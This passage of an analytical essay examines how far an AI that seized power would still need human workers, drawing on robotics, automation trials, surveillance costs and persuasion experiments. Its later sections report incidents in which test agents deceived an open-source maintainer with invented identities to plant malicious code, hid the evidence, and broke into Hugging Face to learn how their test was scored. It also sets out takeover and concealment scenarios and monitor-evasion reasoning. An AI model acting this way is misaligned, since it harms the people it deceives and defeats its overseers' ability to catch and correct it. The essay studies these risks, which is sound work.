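Brooks doubts that humanoids will take over manual work nearly this soon, mainly because of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

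Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope that robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of video, as language models learned to write from large amounts of text. Brooks argues that earlier successes of this kind relied on data engineers already knew how to capture. Speech recognition, for example, built on a century of work on transmitting voices by telephone. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Teaching robots by remote control has a similar limitation, because the operator gets little sense of force through the robot's wrists and can control its fingers only crudely. Holson guesses from videos that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for plugging in a cable.

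Brooks also says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most robots still use two parallel jaws or a suction cup. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories. He also has a stake in the argument, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors ask why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

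Binder replies that control has held robots back more than hardware has. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded using a prosthetic hook with two rigid fingers. If a person can do skilled work with such crude tools, he argues, a sufficiently capable AI could too. The amputees' work is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone wearing a hook still feels its pull through the arm and shoulder, and Brooks stresses that people use their whole bodies to sense force. Remote surgery is a better example, though a surgeon works on a prepared patient with staff standing by.

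Brooks is criticizing a plan to put humanoids into existing jobs without changing the workplace. Binder's argument doesn't depend on that plan, because he expects machines to replace the human workstation as well as the human. A robot arm with a built-in screwdriver, for example, never needs to pick one up. Brooks himself expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that look like neither people nor today's humanoids. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the work can be redesigned. That is easier in a new factory than in an old substation where a fitter has to reach behind a pipe, and the repair work an AI's survival would depend on is more like the work in the substation.

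Cost is a smaller obstacle than building a robot that does the job without a person nearby to step in when it fails. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that machines that lift real weights cannot shrink as chips have, so their price might fall by a factor of four at most. But prices may not have to fall much further. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it worked one eight-hour shift a day at half human speed, it would take 250 days, which many businesses would still accept.

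Limited power and minerals seem likely to slow an automated economy rather than stop it. Mining is only about 1% of the output of Binder's automated economy, so even a large rise in its cost would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run short once the economy had grown several times over. Binder estimates that if the machines used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person, enough for 10,000 robots each using as much energy as a human body. Eventually the planet could not radiate the waste heat fast enough, but that limit is far too remote to protect anyone while an AI still needed workers.

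Local obstacles to building are more immediate. Shulman notes that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and he expects construction to go to places that allow it once the profits are large enough. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, adds that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If a power line has to last only until a much bigger one replaces it, its builders can skip much of the work that slows today's projects.

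A table of 402 industries cannot show everything that could delay growth, because it combines products that are not interchangeable and records purchases in dollars. A mirror that only one firm can make looks no more important than any other purchase of the same price. Averages are good enough for predicting demand for steel, but they can badly underestimate how long it takes to reproduce a lithography machine that its makers spent decades learning to build. Binder could fairly answer that AI able to do all mental work would have the makers' expertise, but it would still lack the part of their skill that they learned with their hands and never wrote down.

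Binder does allow for some tasks that machines cannot do. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. An AI that wanted to stop depending on people would therefore need 5% of today's workforce at today's level of output, but the whole of it after twentyfold growth. It could reduce its dependence by growing more slowly, at the risk of falling behind a rival that did not. Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by the time production has grown twentyfold. That is likely enough if the four or five doublings take four or five years, but it is a guess about technology that his tables cannot support.

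### Forecasts of robots and automation

Market forecasts don't assume anything like an industrial explosion. Omdia's forecast, reported in Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026), extends furthest into the future. The last two rows of the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023.

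| Forecast | Made by | Date made | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 655,000 in 2026, 806,000 in 2029 | IFR | September 2026 | Industrial robots installed per year |
| More than 50,000 in 2026 | Counterpoint, in The Standard | August 2026 | Humanoids shipped |
| About 60,000 in 2026, half a million by 2030 | Smart Analytics Global, in WAM | August 2026 | Humanoids shipped |
| 90,000 in 2026, 1.2 million by 2030 | Bank of America, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | Humanoids shipped |
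| Nearly 2.6 million in 2035 | Omdia, in Gizmochina | January 2026 | Humanoids shipped per year |
| More than ten years away | Brooks | September 2025 | First profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity |
| 50% chance by 2047 | AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| 50% chance by 2116 | AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation |

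The last two answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. They place nearly the same event 69 years apart, which suggests that the researchers had no settled view of when it would happen. The survey is also old for this field. In January 2026, Cotra and Lee defined their terms more carefully and still differed by decades on when machines could do without people.

If humanoid shipments grew at a steady rate from 13,000 in 2025 to Omdia's forecast of 2.6 million in 2035, makers would have shipped a little over 6 million in total by then. A robot that never rested could work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 6 million robots might replace 25 million people if they were as capable and never broke down. That is within the range of Cotra's guess for the number of people who sustain today's AI. Realistic robots would fall well short of that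 range, and by 2035 there would presumably be much more AI to sustain. The comparison is only a rough check, because ordinary industrial robots and self-driving lorries would also do some of the work.

Binder and Kokotajlo consider what would happen once AI can do all mental work. Binder says nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. In September 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2029, and he gave a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress. A sceptic about robots who accepts the market forecasts could therefore still be wrong about the 2030s if AI masters mental work first and robots follow quickly.

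IFR's figures would eventually show such a change. Its forecast for 2026 to 2029 implies that annual installations will grow by about 7% a year, a rate that would double them in ten years. But IFR didn't publish its count for 2025 until September 2026, nearly nine months after the year ended. If robot production were doubling every year, it would have risen by about two-thirds in those months.

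## Trials of AI in clerical work, policing and surveillance

The paperwork that Dutch registrars did in 1941 no longer requires physical work, so an AI that took power might be able to do it long before it could repair a power station. Trials in real offices have produced more modest results than this suggests, partly because governments have mostly used AI to assist officials rather than replace them.

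### Office work

In the largest government trial, 20,000 British officials in 12 departments and agencies used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, word-processing and spreadsheet software, from September to December 2024. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it. The time saved, which the officials estimated themselves, is about 6% of a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes, or the time of roughly 1,200 full-time staff across the trial.

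Much of the saving might come from email. Computer Weekly cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that public sector workers spend 30 minutes a day on email and that AI drafting could cut this by 70%, or 21 minutes. The tool may therefore have done very little to change the less routine parts of an official's job.

The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own share of the trial. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest at random. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* describes how the department combined usage data with diaries, interviews and observed exercises. Most uses saved a little time, and writing saved the most, but some tasks took longer with Copilot. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) adds that the evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more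 productive. Volunteers were probably keener on the tool than their colleagues, so the satisfaction scores may be too high. In the department's survey, 22% of users said they had noticed the tool making things up, which would matter more in a population register than in a draft email. The department left value for money to a later study.

In *No Man's Hand* (2024), the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports with or without AI drafts based on body-camera recordings. Across 755 reports, the drafts did not make the officers faster.

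These trials measure how much faster a person works with help, so they are weak evidence of what a machine could do alone. Company data are more relevant, though less independent. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude could do large parts of data-entry work but that its success rate fell as tasks grew longer. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software mostly have it complete tasks automatically, while people in the chat application more often work through a task with it. But the most common uses are mostly coding, so the data contain little about registers or ration cards.

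Australia once removed the clerks from a large government process, using technology much cruder than today's AI. From 2015 its welfare agency used a scheme later known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between a person's tax records and benefit claims. The new system averaged the person's annual income over 26 fortnights and issued a demand for repayment if the result did not fit the claims. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the rest of the year would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits.

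In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, some of it taken directly by the agency from benefits and tax refunds. With a simple formula, the agency had issued false demands on a scale that would otherwise have required a great many clerks.

An AI ruler could tolerate some of the mistakes that brought down a scheme like Robodebt. If it cared nothing for the population, it would not mind sending rations to the wrong street. But it would still need accurate records of who could do which job, to avoid sending its electricians to dig ditches.

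### Running a large organisation

A ministry also has to divide work among thousands of people and notice when something goes wrong. AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for this kind of coordination. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure of how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, and applied it to Anthropic.

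The measure runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the areas measured had reached AL5.

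Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI work is risky.

The figures on supervision are at least as relevant to government. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 decisions in August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those went to a person. In outline this is supervisory administration, with people in the role of the German officials and machines in the role of the Dutch clerks. The figures don't measure how many serious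 problems both monitors missed.

METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also thought this might change soon.

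The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index of test results. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, however, employees who used the newest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. The British trial found a similar gap, at a much lower level, between the time that individuals saved and what their department produced.

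In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. Outsiders cannot easily check the newer findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence in this area depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the tests most people rely on may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice.

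In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities, on its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the institute's standard for an employee. A model that falls short as a researcher might still make a good registrar, since a registrar's tasks are more repetitive. But running a country also includes many jobs that are less predictable than either.

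The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, and that human review of code had become the bottleneck. People review an AI's work to catch its mistakes and to keep control of it. An AI that had taken power would need review only to catch mistakes and could assign it to other AI systems, so it might run an organisation with fewer people than a company using the same models. Any errors that all its systems shared would then go uncorrected.

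### Watching a population

East Germany shows how much labour it took to watch a population before surveillance could be automated. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. It had one staff member for every 180 inhabitants, or one for every 59 if informers are counted, whereas occupied France had one German policeman for every 5,400. Not all of the 91,000 worked on domestic surveillance, since the total includes bodyguards, passport officers and foreign intelligence staff.

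Even so, the Stasi could hear only a small part of what East Germans said. A 2007 study led by the psychologist Matthias Mehl recorded students and found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. At 150 words a minute, that is 107 minutes of speech. If everyone in East Germany had talked as much, then

16.4 million × 107 minutes ≈ 29 million hours of speech a day

The table compares people and machines for this task, assuming that a listener works five eight-hour shifts a week. The machine figures use OpenAI's list price of 0.6 cents a minute for Whisper transcription and a typical 2025 price for small language models of 10 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that the models process).

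| Way of monitoring all speech | What it would take |
|---|---|
| People listening | About 5.1 million full-time listeners, nearly a third of the population |
| Machine transcription | About $3.8 billion a year |
| A small language model reading the transcripts | About $13 million a year |

Transcription would cost about $230 per inhabitant a year, or less if the AI ran free software on its own chips. A small model would miss irony and code words that a good informer might catch, but the cost is low enough that a better model could reread anything suspicious many times.

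Shulman thinks the equipment needed to make the recordings already exists. He told Patel that there are billions of smartphones and enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone alive. His claim applies after a government has surrendered to an AI and the AI's forces control the sky. He also mentions a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which people must carry a device that can kill them by remote control if it detects rebellion. Satellites and other sensors would find anyone without one. Shulman concludes that an insurgency could not succeed under these conditions, and that people would have to stop a takeover much earlier.

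There may be enough cameras and microphones in total, but they are not everywhere. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. People who own phones can leave them at home, and rebels would have good reason to. A missing phone can look suspicious in a city, but much less so in a village where the signal often fails.

Israel's search for hostages in Gaza recently tested how well a modern army can find people in a small territory. Israel controlled the air over Gaza and had long monitored its telephone network. In the two years after October 2023, its military operations brought back eight hostages alive, while negotiated deals freed most of the others. Hamas kept many of them in tunnels, where monitoring phones and searching from the air are of little use. The army also held back at times for fear of killing the hostages. An AI hunting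 rebels would not have that constraint, so the case probably overstates the difficulty the AI would face.

False alarms are a separate problem, and how bad they are depends on what the system has to recognise. Face matching has become much more accurate. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police compared more than three million faces with watchlists and reported 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. These figures leave out people on a watchlist whom the systems failed to recognise.

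Recognising an intention is much harder than recognising a face. Suppose that one East German in 10,000 is planning sabotage, and that a system detects 90% of the plotters but also flags 1% of everyone else (all three figures are invented). It would flag about 1,500 plotters and 164,000 innocent people:

share of alerts that are correct = 1,476 / (1,476 + 164,000) ≈ 0.9%

A human police force could not investigate that many people properly. An AI could re-examine each person's conversations, payments and movements over months before sending anyone to their home. Anthropic's monitoring already works roughly like this when it reduces 100,000 flagged records to 50 cases. But more checking helps only if the recordings contain the relevant evidence, and two people who plan an attack while walking without their phones leave no recording of their conversation.

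### Making arrests

The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but the regime still fell. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police, soldiers and factory militia stood by. Local leaders did not order them to fire, and no clear order came from Berlin. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance would have made little difference to a government that was unwilling to use force or unsure that its men would obey.

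In London, police officers made all 962 arrests that resulted from the camera alerts. No robot in ordinary police use can climb a staircase, search a flat, handcuff someone who struggles and bring them back unharmed. Brooks's doubts about robot hands apply here too, and the task is harder when the person being handled resists.

Machines are much better at killing and threatening to kill. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. After a robot carrying explosives attacked their position and another approached, the soldiers surrendered and followed a drone to the Ukrainian lines, where people took them prisoner. If the brigade's own account is accurate, a machine can sometimes make an arrest without touching anyone, provided the person believes the threat and comes out of hiding.

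A ruler that relied on such threats would sometimes have to carry them out. It would lose little by killing people it had no use for, but in the dependent phase the man in the flat might be one of the engineers it needed.

Unmanned systems also need many people to run them. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took about 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who studied the video. An AI could take over the flying and the analysis, but it would still need mechanics and people to load the missiles.

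Software has begun to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones and vehicles. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers were using software that let a group of drones decide among themselves when to strike. The operation needed three people instead of nine. Self-driving taxis need even fewer operators per vehicle. Waymo told the US Congress in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Neither figure includes everyone who charges, repairs and transports the machines. An AI would therefore need fewer people to aim its weapons long before it could do without people to maintain them, and those mechanics would be in a good position to disable the weapons.

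### Authority that machines lack

Officials do more than process information. A mayor's signature makes an order lawful, and people may follow it because they know the mayor. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and operating Diella, so a person was still legally accountable for what the system did.

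In the concealed phase, an AI could use a government agency's authority without anyone noticing. Robodebt's demands came from a government agency that people had dealt with for years, and few of those who paid could have known that no official had checked the sum. An AI that drafted letters for a real tax office would benefit from the same habit of trusting a familiar agency.

AI might also influence the officials who sign. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that bureaucrats' work is cognitive and so among the kinds of work that AI will change most. Using the Covid pandemic as an example, he described trustworthy AI advisers that tell a local official what the country's interests require. Officials tend to avoid blame, and following advice that everyone regards as honest would protect them from it. Politicians could cite the same advice to defend an unpopular decision.

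Shulman presents this as a way to govern better, and stresses that people would need ways to test whether the advice deserved their trust. If those tests failed, the protection from blame would help a misaligned AI just as much. An official in 1941 could see that an order came from the Germans, but an official with a respected AI adviser would have no such warning and might have to justify ignoring its advice. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that many people would distrust an AI however good its record was. That distrust would slow the process where officials have to answer to such people.

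Once an AI had revealed itself, its orders would lose most of this borrowed authority, so it would have a reason to keep human officials in office even if it could do all their paperwork. This qualifies the hypothesis of a reversed shortage, that administrators would be the first people an AI could do without. The AI could replace their labour early and still want their names on its orders. For that purpose it would need far fewer of them than an occupier did, perhaps a cabinet, the heads of the police and the mayors of the larger towns, and each would know that the AI could not easily replace a familiar face.

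## Experiments and incidents in which AI persuaded or directed people

An AI without machines to make arrests or repair pumps could persuade people to do the work, hire them, or take over an organisation that already employed them. Researchers and companies have tested AI as both a persuader and an employer. In July 2026 an AI agent also tried to manipulate people nobody had asked it to contact.

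### Persuading strangers by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. It reports four experiments, run with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In three of them, paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

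| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual persuader did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

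The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This advantage would help an AI recruit people by email or text. The experiments did not cover speech or meetings in person, so it might help less with a guard at a gate.

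In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift 21 pence above the control group's, and the canvassers raised it 7 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI, so part of its success came from getting donors to give more. Giving a famous charity a few pence from an unexpected bonus is also far less to ask of someone than months of work or a crime.

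The effects did not last well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a median of ten months after the conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. If the effect on opinions faded at a steady rate, then

half-life = 10 months × ln 2 / ln(12.9 / 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months

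An AI that depended on changed opinions would therefore have to talk to people again every few months. It could hold millions of conversations at once, but nobody has tested whether repetition maintains the effect. These people would also hear from friends, relatives and opponents, who took no part in the experiment.

Whether persuasion lasts matters much less if the AI needs something only once. An engineer who gives it access to a control system in the afternoon may regret this by evening, but the AI will already have access.

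### Taking orders from a machine

An employer or a ruler mostly needs people to follow instructions, rather than to change what they think. Cormier and colleagues (2013) tested whether people would follow a robot's instructions in an experiment with 27 participants at the University of Manitoba. The participants had the very dull job of renaming computer files by hand in ever larger batches, and they knew that they could leave. When they wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot told them to continue. Of those with the human, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot. The groups were small, but nearly half the people in the robot's group obeyed it to the end without being threatened.

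People can also trust a machine too readily. Robinette and colleagues (2016), at Georgia Tech, filled a corridor with artificial smoke and had a robot point the way out. All 26 participants followed its directions instead of leaving by the door they had entered, although half had just seen it navigate badly. They presumably assumed someone competent had installed it.

In four experiments with about 1,700 participants, Lanz and colleagues (2024) found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. However, Leib and colleagues (2024) found that advice to cheat for money increased cheating equally whether a person or an AI had written it, even when participants knew which. Participants in that experiment kept the money they gained by cheating. An AI might therefore have little trouble persuading people to do what already benefits them,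 but more trouble getting a policeman to obey an order to arrest his neighbour.

Work managed through apps shows that software can direct very large numbers of people. More than seven million people drove or delivered for Uber in 2024. Uber's software offers them jobs, calculates their pay, and can cut off those with poor ratings. Companies are also increasingly using AI to monitor and judge employees in ordinary workplaces, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026).

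App workers sometimes resist. In 2019, drivers at Washington's Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together so that the software would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. In 2020, after the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described couriers breaking traffic laws to meet an algorithm's deadlines, the delivery company Meituan promised its couriers up to eight more minutes. In both cases the workers wanted better terms and kept working.

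Couriers keep working for delivery platforms partly because a company runs the software, pays them, and can be held responsible in court or embarrassed by public criticism. But a courier sees only an address and a fee, and would not notice if a misaligned AI had chosen the address. An AI that secretly controlled a delivery platform would not have to persuade or recruit anyone.

### A shop with an AI manager

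In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, opened a gift shop managed by an agent called Luna. At first Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit.

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and arranged for contractors to paint the shop. Some applicants did not realise they were talking to an AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans*. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna failed to tell its first two employees at the outset that an AI would be their only boss. One of them asked during hiring whether he would ever speak to a human, and still took the job after Luna said no.

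People painted walls, stocked shelves and watched for shoplifters on the instructions of Luna, an AI, but it managed the shop poorly. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. By August it had three employees, and it had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Employees had arrived late 27 times, and Luna had told them not to worry. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* relays these details from the New York Times and puts the shop's losses at $62,000. One employee, Kaia Rivera, said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

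In August the shop became famous for a dismissal, which TIME reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The headline overstates the AI's role. Andon Labs acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon's researchers asked Luna to look up its own attendance policy, which it seemed to have lost track of, and to judge whether a repeatedly late employee was still suitable. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, recommended dismissal and offered a final warning as an alternative. People reviewed the recommendation and told the employee, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*.

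Andon Labs also signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employed the staff, with guaranteed pay. A better model would make fewer scheduling mistakes, but it would still need a person or company that could sign a lease and enter into contracts. In the concealed phase, an AI would have to recruit or deceive such a front before it could employ many people openly. In Karnofsky's scenario, a handful of human allies fill this role.

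### Renting people by the task

An AI could use online marketplaces to hire people without formally employing them. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the browser for GPT-4, so the test is evidence that the model could deceive a worker, but not that it could run the whole transaction itself.

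RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, promised to make such hiring routine by letting AI agents post physical jobs for people to sign up to do. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's claim that more than 776,000 people had signed up, and notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer.

The number of sign-ups is very weak evidence of how much work people did. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by the software company Artificial Studio, summarises an investigation of the platform by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A computer specialist had downloaded the site's unprotected data in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every one recorded zero bookings. Three people who had publicly said that a bot hired them told the newspaper that they had approached the bot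 themselves. The blog post is a second-hand account and covers only the site's first weeks.

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour, but none contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself, but after two days he had still earned nothing. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic as a promotion for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

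Later data show more activity, though still not much. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that 99 of 303 listings in February were posted through software rather than the website. AI agents may have posted them, but so may people using scripts. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings at the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of the 779 that advertised an actual task, requesters or the site had already cancelled 404, and only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot.

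Those 72 listings came from 20 account names. Three-quarters of the listings asked for something physical, compared with 45% of those under human names, as one would expect from requesters that can't do physical tasks themselves. But the labels come from users or the platform, and nobody has checked them. One rival site had a single listing and another had none. YeckehZaare could see the listings, but not whether anyone did the work or was paid.

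RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator lists live projects, including a laundromat with an AI manager, but it is promotional and gives no figures. The better-documented example is still Andon's shop, where Luna found its painter through an ordinary marketplace. An AI that needed a box moved would probably do best to use TaskRabbit or a courier firm, whose workers already expect to work for strangers.

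### False identities and a refusal

The most worrying case of an AI trying to use people arose by accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

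In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, which maintainers, often volunteers, approve or reject. The agent researched the maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

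Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task, which in some runs looked impossible by legitimate means because of a mistake in the instructions. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed the people were real. The incident shows that an AI can decide on its own that a person is the obstacle and invent other people to pressure that person, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted power.

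The maintainer's refusal also contrasts with the persuasion experiments, in which AI beat world champions. Volunteers in those experiments had little way to check a claim about policy and no reason to suspect their partner, whereas the maintainer could read the code and judged strangers' proposals as part of his normal work. One refusal is weak evidence, though, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An AI could also approach hundreds of maintainers and would need only one to agree.

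In the same month, OpenAI's agents carried out a far larger operation without recruiting anyone. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

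OpenAI's agents did not need human accomplices because all their targets were on computers. The Record similarly describes AISI's agent as relying mainly on deceiving people and the others as relying on technical attacks. An AI in the concealed phase might likewise steal money, data or computing power without recruits, and turn to people only when it needed a building, a signature or physical work.

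The agents still depended on people who did not know what they were helping. OpenAI paid for the computers, and its staff kept them running. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Once the staff understood, they could contain the agents. An AI can easily get this kind of help while nobody suspects it, but people can withdraw it quickly once they do, as long as they still control the machines.

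### Hidden employers and open enemies

Luna's employees knew that their boss was an AI, but they were not knowingly cooperating with a usurper. They worked for Andon Labs, which could overrule Luna and had promised to pay them regardless of what Luna did. Uber drivers similarly know that software assigns their jobs, and they trust the company behind it. Whose purposes the machine serves matters more to a worker than whether a machine gives the orders, and a misaligned AI would have strong reason to hide its purposes.

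The evidence that an AI could obtain unwitting help is therefore fairly good. It takes no exceptional powers of persuasion to pay a decorator for painting a wall. The limit is more likely to be secrecy. Suppose that each person an AI hires for an odd job has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming suspicious and alerting someone who investigates (an invented rate). The chance that nobody does so is

0.999^n

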